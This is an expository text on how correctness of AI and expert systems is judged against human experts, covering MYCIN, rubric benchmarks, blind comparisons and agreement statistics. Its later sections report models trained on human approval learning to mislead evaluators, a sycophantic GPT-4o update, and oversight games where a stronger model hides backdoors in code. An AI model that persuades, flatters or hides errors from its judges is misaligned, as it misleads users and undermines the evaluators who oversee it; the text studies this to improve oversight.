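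## Counting any output that experts accept as correct

Even reviewers who never make mistakes may each recommend only one of several good options. Strict matching then counts the other good options as errors, as it did with the three equally good drugs.

The remedy is to require a system's output to belong to a set of acceptable outputs instead of equaling a single one. The acceptable set A(x) contains all the outputs that qualified judges would accept for input x, and a system f is correct if f(x) ∈ A(x) for every x. If all three drugs are in A(x), a system that always recommends the first and a system that always recommends the second are both correct.

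*A TURING Test Scenario to Estimate an AI System's Validity* (Jantke, Knauf and Abel, 1997) expresses the same idea by treating correct behaviour as a relation rather than a function, so an input can have several correct outputs instead of exactly one. Its example is chess, where most positions allow more than one reasonable move.

Testers can show the judges f(x) and ask whether they accept it, instead of writing out A(x) in advance. This makes the definition usable for outputs such as a page of tax advice, where nobody could list all the acceptable texts.

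For the housing grant, A(x) can contain "grant", "refuse" or both. For an applicant who lives outside the city, A(x) = {refuse}. If qualified caseworkers consider either decision defensible, A(x) contains both, and either recommendation is correct. Suppose both decisions are defensible in 200 files, half from men and half from women, and the system grants all the men's applications and refuses all the women's. It is correct on all 200 files, because the definition applies to each file separately and the fault is visible only when files are compared.

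### What the acceptable set leaves open

The definition does not specify how many judges have to accept an output. Let a(x, y) be the share of qualified judges who would accept output y for input x. With a threshold t, the acceptable set is

Aₜ(x) = {y : a(x, y) ≥ t}.

Suppose 90% of specialists would accept the first drug for a patient, 70% the second and 40% the third. If a drug counts as correct when at least 50% of specialists accept it, the first two are correct. With a threshold of 80%, only the first is correct. With 95%, none is, so no system can be correct for this patient. But if one specialist's approval is enough, even an eccentric choice that only one specialist would accept counts as correct.

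Judges may also interpret "accept" differently. Some accept only what they would have recommended themselves, while others accept anything they would not object to a colleague doing. The instructions have to define the word, or the result will partly reflect how each judge interpreted it.

The set of accepted outputs also depends on what the judges know. A doctor who sees only the first day's file may accept a drug that they would reject after seeing the next day's test results. In a fair test, the judges should have only the information that the system had. But if the test is meant to find out whether the patient got better, the judges also need the later results.

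### Three roles for experts

In *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002) distinguish three ways to use experts in an evaluation. Experts can do the system's task themselves, and the evaluator combines their answers into a reference standard. They can judge the system's outputs directly. Or they can serve as comparison subjects, whose performance helps show whether the system's is good enough.

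Experts can write the reference standard before they see any output, so the system cannot influence them, and the evaluator can reuse their answers to test later systems. But if three doctors list two suitable drugs and the system recommends a third that they would have accepted, the system gets no credit. Experts who judge outputs directly can accept the third drug. However, they have to review each new system's outputs, and a well-written recommendation may persuade them to accept something they would never have proposed.

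Experts can also serve as comparison subjects, whose scores put the system's score in context. A system that gives acceptable advice in 65 of 100 cases does poorly if specialists manage 90, but impressively if they manage 55. The specialists need to be scored against a standard other than their own answers, since anyone scored against their own answers gets everything right.

Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, replied that evaluators should use expert opinion only when no reliable external standard is available. A biopsy or autopsy may establish the diagnosis. If not, researchers can follow patients for a long time under fixed rules until the diagnosis becomes clear, and drop those whose diagnosis stays unclear. (Dropping them may remove the cases for which doctors most need advice.)

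In Miller's example of how experts can mislead, a program uses its description of lupus to generate an imaginary patient with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. A panel of experts decides that Lyme disease is the best diagnosis. Neither lupus nor Lyme disease should be the standard, because a true expert would say that these findings do not point to any specific disease. Miller observes that experts rarely say this when consulted as experts. If the evaluation form has no box for "cannot tell", A(x) will contain diagnoses that the evidence does not support.

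Miller also argues that the final test of a system is whether people do a task better with it than without it. Berner (2003) notes in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that researchers still disagreed about how to apply this test. An acceptable recommendation may not improve anyone's decision if, for instance, it arrives too late, as the emergency clinicians complained.

### The MYCIN evaluation

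MYCIN was a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes two early tests on patients with blood infections. Five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice in the first test, and five from Stanford and five from elsewhere reviewed it in the second. The approval rate was about 75% both times. This disappointed the developers, who wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients.

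These evaluators knew they were judging a computer. One objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and that a person would need to see such a patient to judge. The developers suspected that evaluators were holding the program to a stricter standard than they would apply to a human consultant. They also did not know what approval rate a human consultant would get.

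Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, designed a third study to deal with both problems. The task was to choose drugs for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, before the laboratory had identified the cause.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case, and no more than three viral ones. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment. They gave the summaries to MYCIN and to five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. These eight people could use any books and take as long as they wanted. Including the treatment the hospital had actually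 given, each case had ten prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, then acted as evaluators. For each case, the researchers gave them the summary and the ten prescriptions, and asked them to make their own recommendation and then rate each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the evaluators did not know that one came from a program. Ten prescribers had each treated ten cases, so the eight evaluators gave 800 ratings in total. The table counts both "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" as acceptable.

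| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by at least five of eight evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
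| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest share of acceptable ratings, 65%, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. A majority of evaluators accepted its treatment in 7 of 10 cases, compared with an average of 4.4 for the faculty specialists.

Counting majority verdicts instead of individual ratings widens the gap between MYCIN and the faculty. If each evaluator independently accepted MYCIN's prescriptions 65% of the time, at least five of the eight would agree to accept about 71% of them. At the faculty's rate of 55.5%, the figure would be about 49%. A difference of under 10 points in the ratings becomes one of 22 points in the verdicts, without any change in the prescriptions. Requiring all eight evaluators to accept a prescription would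 lower MYCIN's figure to about 3%.

One of MYCIN's three failures shows how much the threshold can matter. MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the eight evaluators had also prescribed penicillin, but the other four had prescribed it with a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. If the study had required acceptance by half of the evaluators instead of more than half, MYCIN would probably have passed this case.

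### Acceptance and the pathogen

The last column of the table uses a different criterion, whether the drugs worked against the pathogen that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN, three faculty members and the hospital's own doctors met this criterion in all ten cases.

Expert acceptance and coverage of treatable pathogens sometimes give different results. Faculty 5 never missed a treatable pathogen but had the second-lowest acceptance rate, while Faculty 1 missed one and had the second-highest, after MYCIN. The three MYCIN prescriptions that lacked majority acceptance would all have covered the pathogen.

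Covering the pathogen is too easy a test by itself, because a doctor can pass it by prescribing many drugs. The hospital's doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. The test doesn't account for the harm extra drugs can do through toxic effects and by encouraging further infections. It also doesn't account for pathogens that were likely given the evidence but turned out to be absent, even though a careful doctor would have covered them.

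It can also be too harsh. *The Problem of Evaluation* imagines a patient for whom MYCIN covers four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that none of the experts expected it. The developers considered MYCIN correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. This is a reasonable way to judge a decision made under uncertainty. It would be a poor rule if the experts kept overlooking the same bacterium, because the later finding would then be evidence that A(x) itself was mistaken.

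### How much ten cases can show

Yu and colleagues describe the number of cases as their study's main limitation, and explain that rating 100 prescriptions already took a lot of the evaluators' time. A program that missed the pathogen in one case out of ten would get through ten cases without a miss about 35% of the time, and one that missed it in a quarter of cases would do so about 6% of the time.

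The 800 ratings do not solve this problem, since they concern only ten patients. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers (p < 0.01). But that test covers the whole group, including a student with an acceptance rate of 30%, so it does not show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. MYCIN led Faculty 1 by two ratings out of 80.

The evaluators also often disagreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two evaluators gave the same verdict on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time on average. They accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, and two people each accepting 53.5% at random would agree about 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, three to five of the eight evaluators accepted, so there was no two-thirds majority either way. Differences in leniency did not explain the disagreement. Easier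 cases would probably have produced more consensus, but they would have tested the prescribers less.

Evaluators contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings (4.6%). In 15 cases, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to their own recommendation, and in 22, an evaluator rated identical treatments differently. Some evaluators seem to have considered the doses, even though they were instructed to judge only the choice of drugs.

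The developers later scored the evaluators' own recommendations in the same way, using the ratings that the other evaluators had given to matching prescriptions. These specialists averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN, which had outscored all nine human prescribers. The study is good evidence that MYCIN's advice on difficult meningitis cases was about as acceptable as the Stanford faculty's, but it is weak evidence about how often MYCIN would fail.

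### Validating expert systems with a Turing test

Jantke and colleagues turned this kind of blind rating into a general procedure. Their inspiration was Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a person questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. They accept the criticism that passing Turing's test shows only that a program can fool people. In their version, experts judge whether each anonymous answer is right instead of guessing who wrote it.

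1. Each of n experts solves m test cases, and so does the system.
2. The testers remove the names and mix the solutions.
3. Each expert rates every solution as correct or incorrect and says whether they are sure. The expert may also decline to rate it.
4. The testers combine the ratings into a score for the system.

With five experts and 20 cases, this produces 120 solutions and 600 ratings. The experts also unknowingly rate their own solutions, which shows whether they are consistent.

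The procedure assumes idealised experts. Let R be the relation that pairs each input with all its correct outputs, and let Eᵢ be the set of pairs that expert i would endorse. An expert should endorse only correct outputs, so Eᵢ ⊆ R, and should know at least one correct output for every input that has one. A team is competent if its members together know all the correct outputs, meaning the union of the Eᵢ equals R. Nobody has direct access to R, so the testers use the union to estimate it.

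This works badly if the experts are unreliable, because the union includes every wrong answer that any one of them endorses. It also leaves out right answers that none of them knows. If a chess program found a brilliant new move, for example, the estimated R would not include it. And as Jantke and colleagues acknowledge, an expert who shares an error with the system cannot detect it.

To reduce the influence of weak experts, they give each expert i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each test case:

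wᵢ = (s + c + k + b)/6 + e/3.

Here, s measures how willing the expert was to answer and rate, and c is the share of the other solutions that the expert rated with certainty. The term k is 1 if the expert accepted their own anonymous solution, and b is 1 if they were sure about that rating; otherwise each is 0. The term e is the share of the other experts' confident ratings of this expert's solution that were positive. The system's score on the case is the weighted share of confident ratings of its answer that were positive.

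Two-thirds of an expert's weight depends on their own confidence and consistency, so an expert who is fully confident and consistent but completely wrong still gets at least 0.67. Suppose experts B and C share a mistake, A has the right answer, and all three are fully confident and consistent. B and C approve each other's solutions, so each gets a weight of 0.83, while A gets 0.67. If the system gives A's answer, it scores 0.67/(0.67 + 0.83 + 0.83), or 29%. If it makes B and C's mistake, it scores 71%. A simple vote would have given 33% and 67%, so the weights slightly increase the advantage of the wrong answer. As with Dawid and Skene's method, agreement among the experts can reveal an error made by one of them, but it makes experts who share an error seem competent.

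### Rubrics written by experts

Language models produce long answers, and a page of medical or legal advice is harder to judge than a choice of drug. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write in advance for each question. Someone else can then apply the list, so the experts don't have to judge every answer.

Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method in *HealthBench*, working with 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 3 for explaining why, but lose 5 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that did all three would get 5 of the 10 available points, or 50%. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%, and GPT-4o scored 32%. A language model applied the criteria, and it agreed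 with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

An answer can earn most of a rubric's points and still contain a mistake that makes it unacceptable, or miss many optional points and still be good advice. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that physicians would accept 60% of the answers. To use a rubric to determine which answers are acceptable, somebody has to decide which criteria an answer must meet.

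The EU AI Act challenge by Virgolin and colleagues reports both a loose score, the share of all criteria met, and a strict score, which counts only answers that meet every criterion.

Strict correctness matches the membership definition, with A(x) as the set of answers that meet every criterion. Five developers entered their own systems in the challenge, and Virgolin and colleagues added three general-purpose ones. These are the results for single questions without a preceding conversation:

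| System | Loose correctness | Strict correctness | Professional, clear tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 95.4% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Ansvar AI | 95.1% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with document retrieval | 95.4% | 89.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 94.4% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7% | 81.2% | 99.1% |
| Anonymous company | 88.7% | 80.6% | 98.5% |
| Older model with built-in search | 83.8% | 70.9% | 99.1% |
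| Anonymous university laboratory | 71.5% | 62.7% | 97.3% |

The choice of measure changes which system ranks first, although the top systems' scores differ very little. The strict scores are not far below the loose ones because questions had only about 2.6 criteria on average.

A language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer met the criteria. A human reviewer checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with all of them. In two of the 50, the model had given different verdicts when it repeated the judgment, so agreement could have been as low as 96%. This is good evidence that the model applied the criteria as intended, but it doesn't show that the criteria, which one author wrote and a second reviewed, were right.

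The question that systems failed most often shows the difference. The question was whether an AI system is high-risk if it only structures information or removes duplicates for a use on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The criterion required a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counted as a failure. Answers failed this criterion in 45 of 48 judgments. Virgolin and colleagues admit that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A lawyer could defend the more cautious answer, because the exception for narrow procedural tasks does not apply to systems that profile people. The benchmark's sample conversation includes this limit. Other experts might well have put "not necessarily" in A(x).

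Rubrics can also be too lenient. As Virgolin and colleagues point out, an answer that meets all the criteria may also contain false claims that go undetected. If a system correctly lists the four conditions in the rubric and invents a fifth, it passes, though an expert reading the whole answer might notice the invention. So a strict score of 90% does not mean that 90% of the answers were free of errors.

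### Blind comparisons with human work

Experts can also compare a system's output with a human's and say which is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from their own work, and the tasks took an average of seven hours each. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and people.

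Graders rated the work of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time. The researchers recommend human graders where possible, but human grading is expensive. They collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in total, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

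Comparing two outputs can show which is better without showing whether either is acceptable. If a lawyer writes an excellent contract and a system writes an adequate one, the system loses, even though a client could safely sign either. If both contracts have a serious mistake, the system may still win or tie. In the MYCIN study, evaluators judged each prescription against what they considered acceptable treatment, so all the prescribers could pass or all could fail on the same case.

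The blinding was also weaker than in the MYCIN study. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but kept the style and content. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model might have judged it more harshly or more leniently. MYCIN's evaluators saw only drugs and doses in a standard format, which revealed much less about their source. A standard format would be difficult to use for a presentation or a legal brief, where the wording and layout are part of the work.

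*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval tasks with language models as judges. The main judge receives the task, a rubric and two anonymous pieces of work, with their order balanced across comparisons. Three different models, compared in pairs, gave exactly the same verdict in 72.3 to 77.2% of cases. That is slightly above the 71% for human graders in GDPval, but it measures agreement between models. If all three share a bias toward the same style of writing, they can agree with each other more than they agree with experts.

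### Approval without correctness

The main objection to defining correctness as acceptance is that training a system on human approval can make it more convincing without making it right more often. Many developers train language models this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

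Suppose 50 of a system's 100 outputs are right, and reviewers accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They accept 45 + 15 = 60 outputs. After training, the system still gets 50 right, but its wrong outputs are now plausible enough that reviewers accept 60% of them, for a total of 45 + 30 = 75. The approval rate has risen by 15 points, while the share of accepted outputs that are right has fallen from 75% to 60%. A caseworker who relies on the approval rate would trust the system more, even though the recommendations that reviewers accept are now wrong more often.

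Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes per item to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. Nobody had trained the model to deceive. Experts with more time would probably have made fewer mistakes, but busy caseworkers also have only minutes for each file.

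This result is a serious problem for acceptance as a definition. If A(x) were whatever these people accepted, the trained model would have become more correct. The new approvals count as mistakes only by another standard, the known answers to the questions and a set of tests for the programs. The definition is easier to defend if it requires the judges to be careful and well informed, but then an actual approval is only evidence that an output belongs to A(x).

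A similar problem appeared in a widely used product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The update combined several changes and was not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

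Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher more directly tested the effect of warmth, a quality people like, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They trained models to sound warmer and then checked their answers. In a 2025 preprint of the study, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The training rewarded warmth, not approval, so the study is indirect evidence about RLHF. But it shows that a change people welcome can come with more errors.

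A pleasing style can also hide existing differences in correctness. In the EU AI Act challenge, every system passed the tone check at least 94.5% of the time, while strict correctness ranged from about 62 to 90%. A reader who judged the advice by its professional wording could hardly have told the best system from the worst.

The standard format in MYCIN's evaluation gave some protection against this because it left little room for persuasion. The city could likewise show caseworkers only the recommendation. But without an explanation, they might miss the fact that justifies a correct recommendation and reject it.

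### Helping the evaluators

Supporters of assisted evaluation would rather improve the judges, using AI to help people find errors they would miss by themselves. If this works, approval becomes better evidence of correctness, and training rewards a system more for being right.

The simplest form of assistance is a critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people a language model's critiques of summaries. These people found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time, but the model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model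 did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

False criticism can do harm even when critiques help overall. In the example above, reviewers accept 45 right outputs and 30 wrong ones after training. Suppose a critic leads them to reject half of those wrong outputs, but also 5 of the right ones. They now accept 40 right outputs and 15 wrong ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 40% to 27%. This is a clear gain if wrong outputs do a lot of harm. But if the outputs are recommendations to award housing grants, rejecting the 5 right ones may deny money to families who were entitled to it.

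In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The models could read and quote from a long text that the judges could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite for a single model that nobody contradicts.

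Much of that gain may come from the debaters passing on information that the judges lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on several kinds of task, using weaker models as judges. Debate helped on questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. A caseworker can usually read the same file as the system, so the housing grant is closer to the tasks with mixed results.

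People can also split the task into smaller parts and judge each separately. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to a whole book. Evaluators could check one step without reading the book. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones. But a step can look fine even if it leaves out a detail that becomes important 200 pages later. The grant rule splits more cleanly, into ten conditions, but only if caseworkers agree that strength on one condition cannot make up for weakness on another.

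All of this gets harder as the gap in ability between the system and its judges grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where the stronger player has an expected score of about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10% when the stronger model tried to hide a harmful backdoor in code. These games were between models, so they are weak evidence about human experts who have weeks to investigate.

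Developers can also train a system on the approval of assisted judges, but it may then learn to produce errors that the critic misses too. To check for this, they need cases whose right answers they know independently and have kept out of training. The housing office has such cases for the plain conditions. A critic can point to the entry that shows an applicant lives outside the city, and the caseworker can check it in seconds. If two models produce opposing arguments about whether four job applications were a reasonable effort, no entry in the file settles the matter, and the caseworker still has to decide.

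## Measuring agreement with humans on a sample of cases

Accepting any output in A(x) solves the problem of equally good answers, but one unacceptable output still makes the system incorrect, and no sample of cases can rule one out. Statistical correctness is a weaker requirement that a sample can support. A system is statistically correct if, for a case x drawn at random from a stated distribution D,

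P(f(x) = H(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

D describes which cases occur and how often, and ε is the largest rate of disagreement the city will tolerate. If D is next year's applications for the housing grant and ε is 1%, the system may differ from the caseworker on at most 1 application in 100 on average. To allow for several good answers, the city can replace f(x) = H(x) with f(x) ∈ A(x), and the arithmetic stays the same.

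### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the system disagrees with the caseworker on a share p of all cases. A random sample of n cases then contains no disagreements with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system that disagrees on at least 1% of cases therefore has less than a 5% chance of showing no disagreements in 300 random cases. In statistical terms, finding no disagreements in 300 cases puts the disagreement rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, finding none in n cases puts the rate below about 3/n with the same confidence, so the city needs about 3,000 cases without a disagreement to put it below 0.1%.

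Three hundred cases are enough whether there are ten thousand possible files or a billion, because the claim is only about the rate of agreement.

Real tests usually find some disagreements. If the city finds one, it needs 473 cases instead of 299 to claim a disagreement rate below 1%. If the system agrees with the caseworker on 255 of 300 files, or 85%, the true agreement rate is probably between 81% and 89%.

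The 95% is the chance that a single test catches a bad system, so it doesn't apply if a developer can keep trying. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions, each disagreeing with the caseworker on 1% of cases, and the city tests each on a new sample of 300. The chance that at least one version shows no disagreements in its sample is about 63%.

### Rare, changed and deliberately chosen cases

A sample drawn from D supports a claim about other cases drawn from D in the same way. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 has just left a violent partner, and the system wrongly refuses every one of them. These errors add only 0.1 percentage points to its rate of disagreement, well within a tolerance of 1%. A random sample of 300 applications also has a 74% chance of including none of these applicants. The city could test this group separately, but it would need about 300 of their files to make the same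 claim about them. With 1,000 applications a year, collecting those files would take about 300 years.

The mix of cases can also change after the test. Suppose 95% of applications are routine, and the system agrees with the caseworker on 99% of them. The other 5% come from people who have just lost their jobs, and the system agrees on only 60% of those. The overall agreement rate is 97%. If a large factory closes and applications from people who have just lost their jobs rise to 30% of the total, agreement falls to 87%, even though the system is the same. H can change as well. If a court rules that caring for a small child is a good reason to turn down a job, last year's sample measures agreement with decisions the caseworker would no longer make.

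People may also choose inputs because the system gets them wrong. Suppose it recommends "grant" for any file with five job applications, even if the applicant turned down an offer for no good reason and the caseworker would refuse. If 1 past file in 2,000 was like this, a random sample of 300 has a 14% chance of containing one. Once an advice website tells people that five applications are enough, such files may become common. A contest in which attackers look for errors, like the one Brown and colleagues proposed, tests for this better than a random sample does.

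Evaluators often choose the cases too. By 1973, MYCIN's developers had run perhaps a hundred cases through the program and revised its rules whenever they found a problem. *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts that two members of the project then encouraged a formal test on randomly selected patients. The earlier cases could not serve as that test because the developers had already fitted the program to them.

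Picking hard cases distorts the result in the other direction. Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, compared language models with engineers at judging whether written product requirements were good. They surveyed engineers about 20 requirements, chosen because the models disagreed on them. This is a sensible way to find where models have trouble, but agreement on these 20 cannot show how often engineers and models would agree on an ordinary list. The survey went to over 300 engineers and got 21 complete responses, so the respondents were not a random sample either.

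### When the reference standard is wrong

So far, H(x) has been correct by definition. If there is an independent correct answer and H(x) sometimes differs from it, the agreement rate is no longer the system's accuracy.

Let a be the share of cases on which the system is right, and r the share on which the reference is right. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that the two make their errors independently. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. The agreement rate is therefore

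ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the reference is right 85% of the time, a perfect system agrees with it on 85% of cases. A system that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%. The formula does not apply to systems that share the reference's errors, and these can score much higher:

| System | Right answers | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
| Errors independent of the reference's | 95% | 81.5% |
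| Errors independent of the reference's | 85% | 74.5% |
| Makes most of the reference's errors and no others | 88% | 97% |
| Copies the reference, including all its errors | 85% | 100% |

A city that chose the system with the highest score would buy one of the two that repeat the caseworkers' mistakes. A system trained on the same caseworkers' past decisions could easily do this. A reference that is only 85% correct is plausible, given how many errors the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified found in answer keys that experts had checked.

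If the city knows r, and the errors really are independent, it can work backwards from the agreement rate s to the system's accuracy:

a = (s + r − 1) / (2r − 1).

For s = 81.5% and r = 85%, this gives 95%. For s = 97% and the same r, it gives an impossible 117%. Unless sampling error explains it, a score above r means that the system and the reference share errors.

*A Validation of an Intelligent Decision-Making Support System for the Nutrition Diagnosis* (Cruz, Martins and colleagues, 2014) tests a program that diagnoses nutritional deficiencies after weight-loss surgery. On fifteen written cases, the program matched the reference standard every time, while individual experts matched it 80 to 93% of the time, depending on the deficiency. But the researchers had already used these cases in a preliminary round, in which they compared experts' answers with the program's and revised the experts'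 answers as a result. Four experts then diagnosed revised versions of the cases and settled their differences by consensus to produce the reference. Because the reference was not fully independent of the program, the perfect score is weak evidence that the program is good. Even with a fully independent reference, fifteen cases without a disagreement would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of disagreement is below about 18%.

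### Agreement by chance

Two people who both refuse most applications will often agree even if neither reads the files. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the agreement rate expected if each side kept its own share of grants and refusals but assigned them to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

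Suppose the system and the caseworker agree on 85% of 200 files, and each refuses 90% of them:

| | Caseworker grants | Caseworker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| System grants | 5 | 15 |
| System refuses | 15 | 165 |

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is so low because, as the table shows, the system approves only 5 of the 20 applicants the caseworker would approve. A program that refused everybody would agree with the caseworker on 90% of the files, but its kappa would be 0. If the system and the caseworker each approved half of the files, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

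One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each answer is. Two caseworkers who are each right on 95% of files, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of them. If half of the applicants deserve the grant, their kappa is 0.81. If only 2% do, it is 0.25, although the caseworkers are equally accurate in both cases. Comparing kappas from two cities with very different applicants therefore makes little sense. Kappa also can't detect a faulty reference, since a system that copies the reference, errors included, gets a perfect 1.

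### How many experts a reliable reference needs

A majority vote can make the reference more accurate. If caseworkers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, a panel of three raises a perfect system's score from 85% to 94%, and a panel of five raises it to 97%.

The number of experts needed depends on the task. *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports* (Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues, 1999) had 24 physicians read reports of chest X-rays and judge whether the patient had each of nine conditions. It measured reliability, roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between cases rather than between raters. The reliability of one physician's answers averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 across conditions, with pneumonia among the least reliable.

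One or two physicians were enough for a reliability of 0.70, but reaching 0.95 took six on average. Hripcsak and colleagues concluded that a single physician whose reliability has been confirmed can produce a reference good enough for overall scores. They recommend six for judging a system case by case. A physician's error on one report hardly changes a score over hundreds of reports, but it reverses the judgment of the system on that report.

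The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, shows how fast the number of experts grows on harder tasks. If one rater has reliability R, the average of k raters has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.70 | Raters needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.19 | 10 | 81 |

The last row uses a figure that Hripcsak and colleagues quote from an earlier study of a more complex task. Few hospitals could find 81 specialists to read the same case. Judging "reasonable effort to find work" may well be more like that complex task than like spotting a condition in an X-ray report.

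Having even six people judge each case takes a lot of time. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussions by having six radiologists review each of 1,100 chest X-rays, which required 6,600 individual readings before any discussion. For the housing grant, six caseworkers who each spent five minutes on every file would need 150 hours in total for 300 files and 1,500 hours for 3,000.

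High reliability also does not guarantee that the answers are right, because caseworkers with the same training may share a mistake.

### Humanly achievable recall and precision

The city still has to decide what score is good enough. Berry proposes using people's scores on the same task. He measures recall, the share of the correct items that the system finds, and precision, the share of the items it returns that are correct. He scores each expert who helps make the reference standard against it in the same way, and averages the results to get the humanly achievable recall and precision. A system can qualify by equalling or beating both averages.

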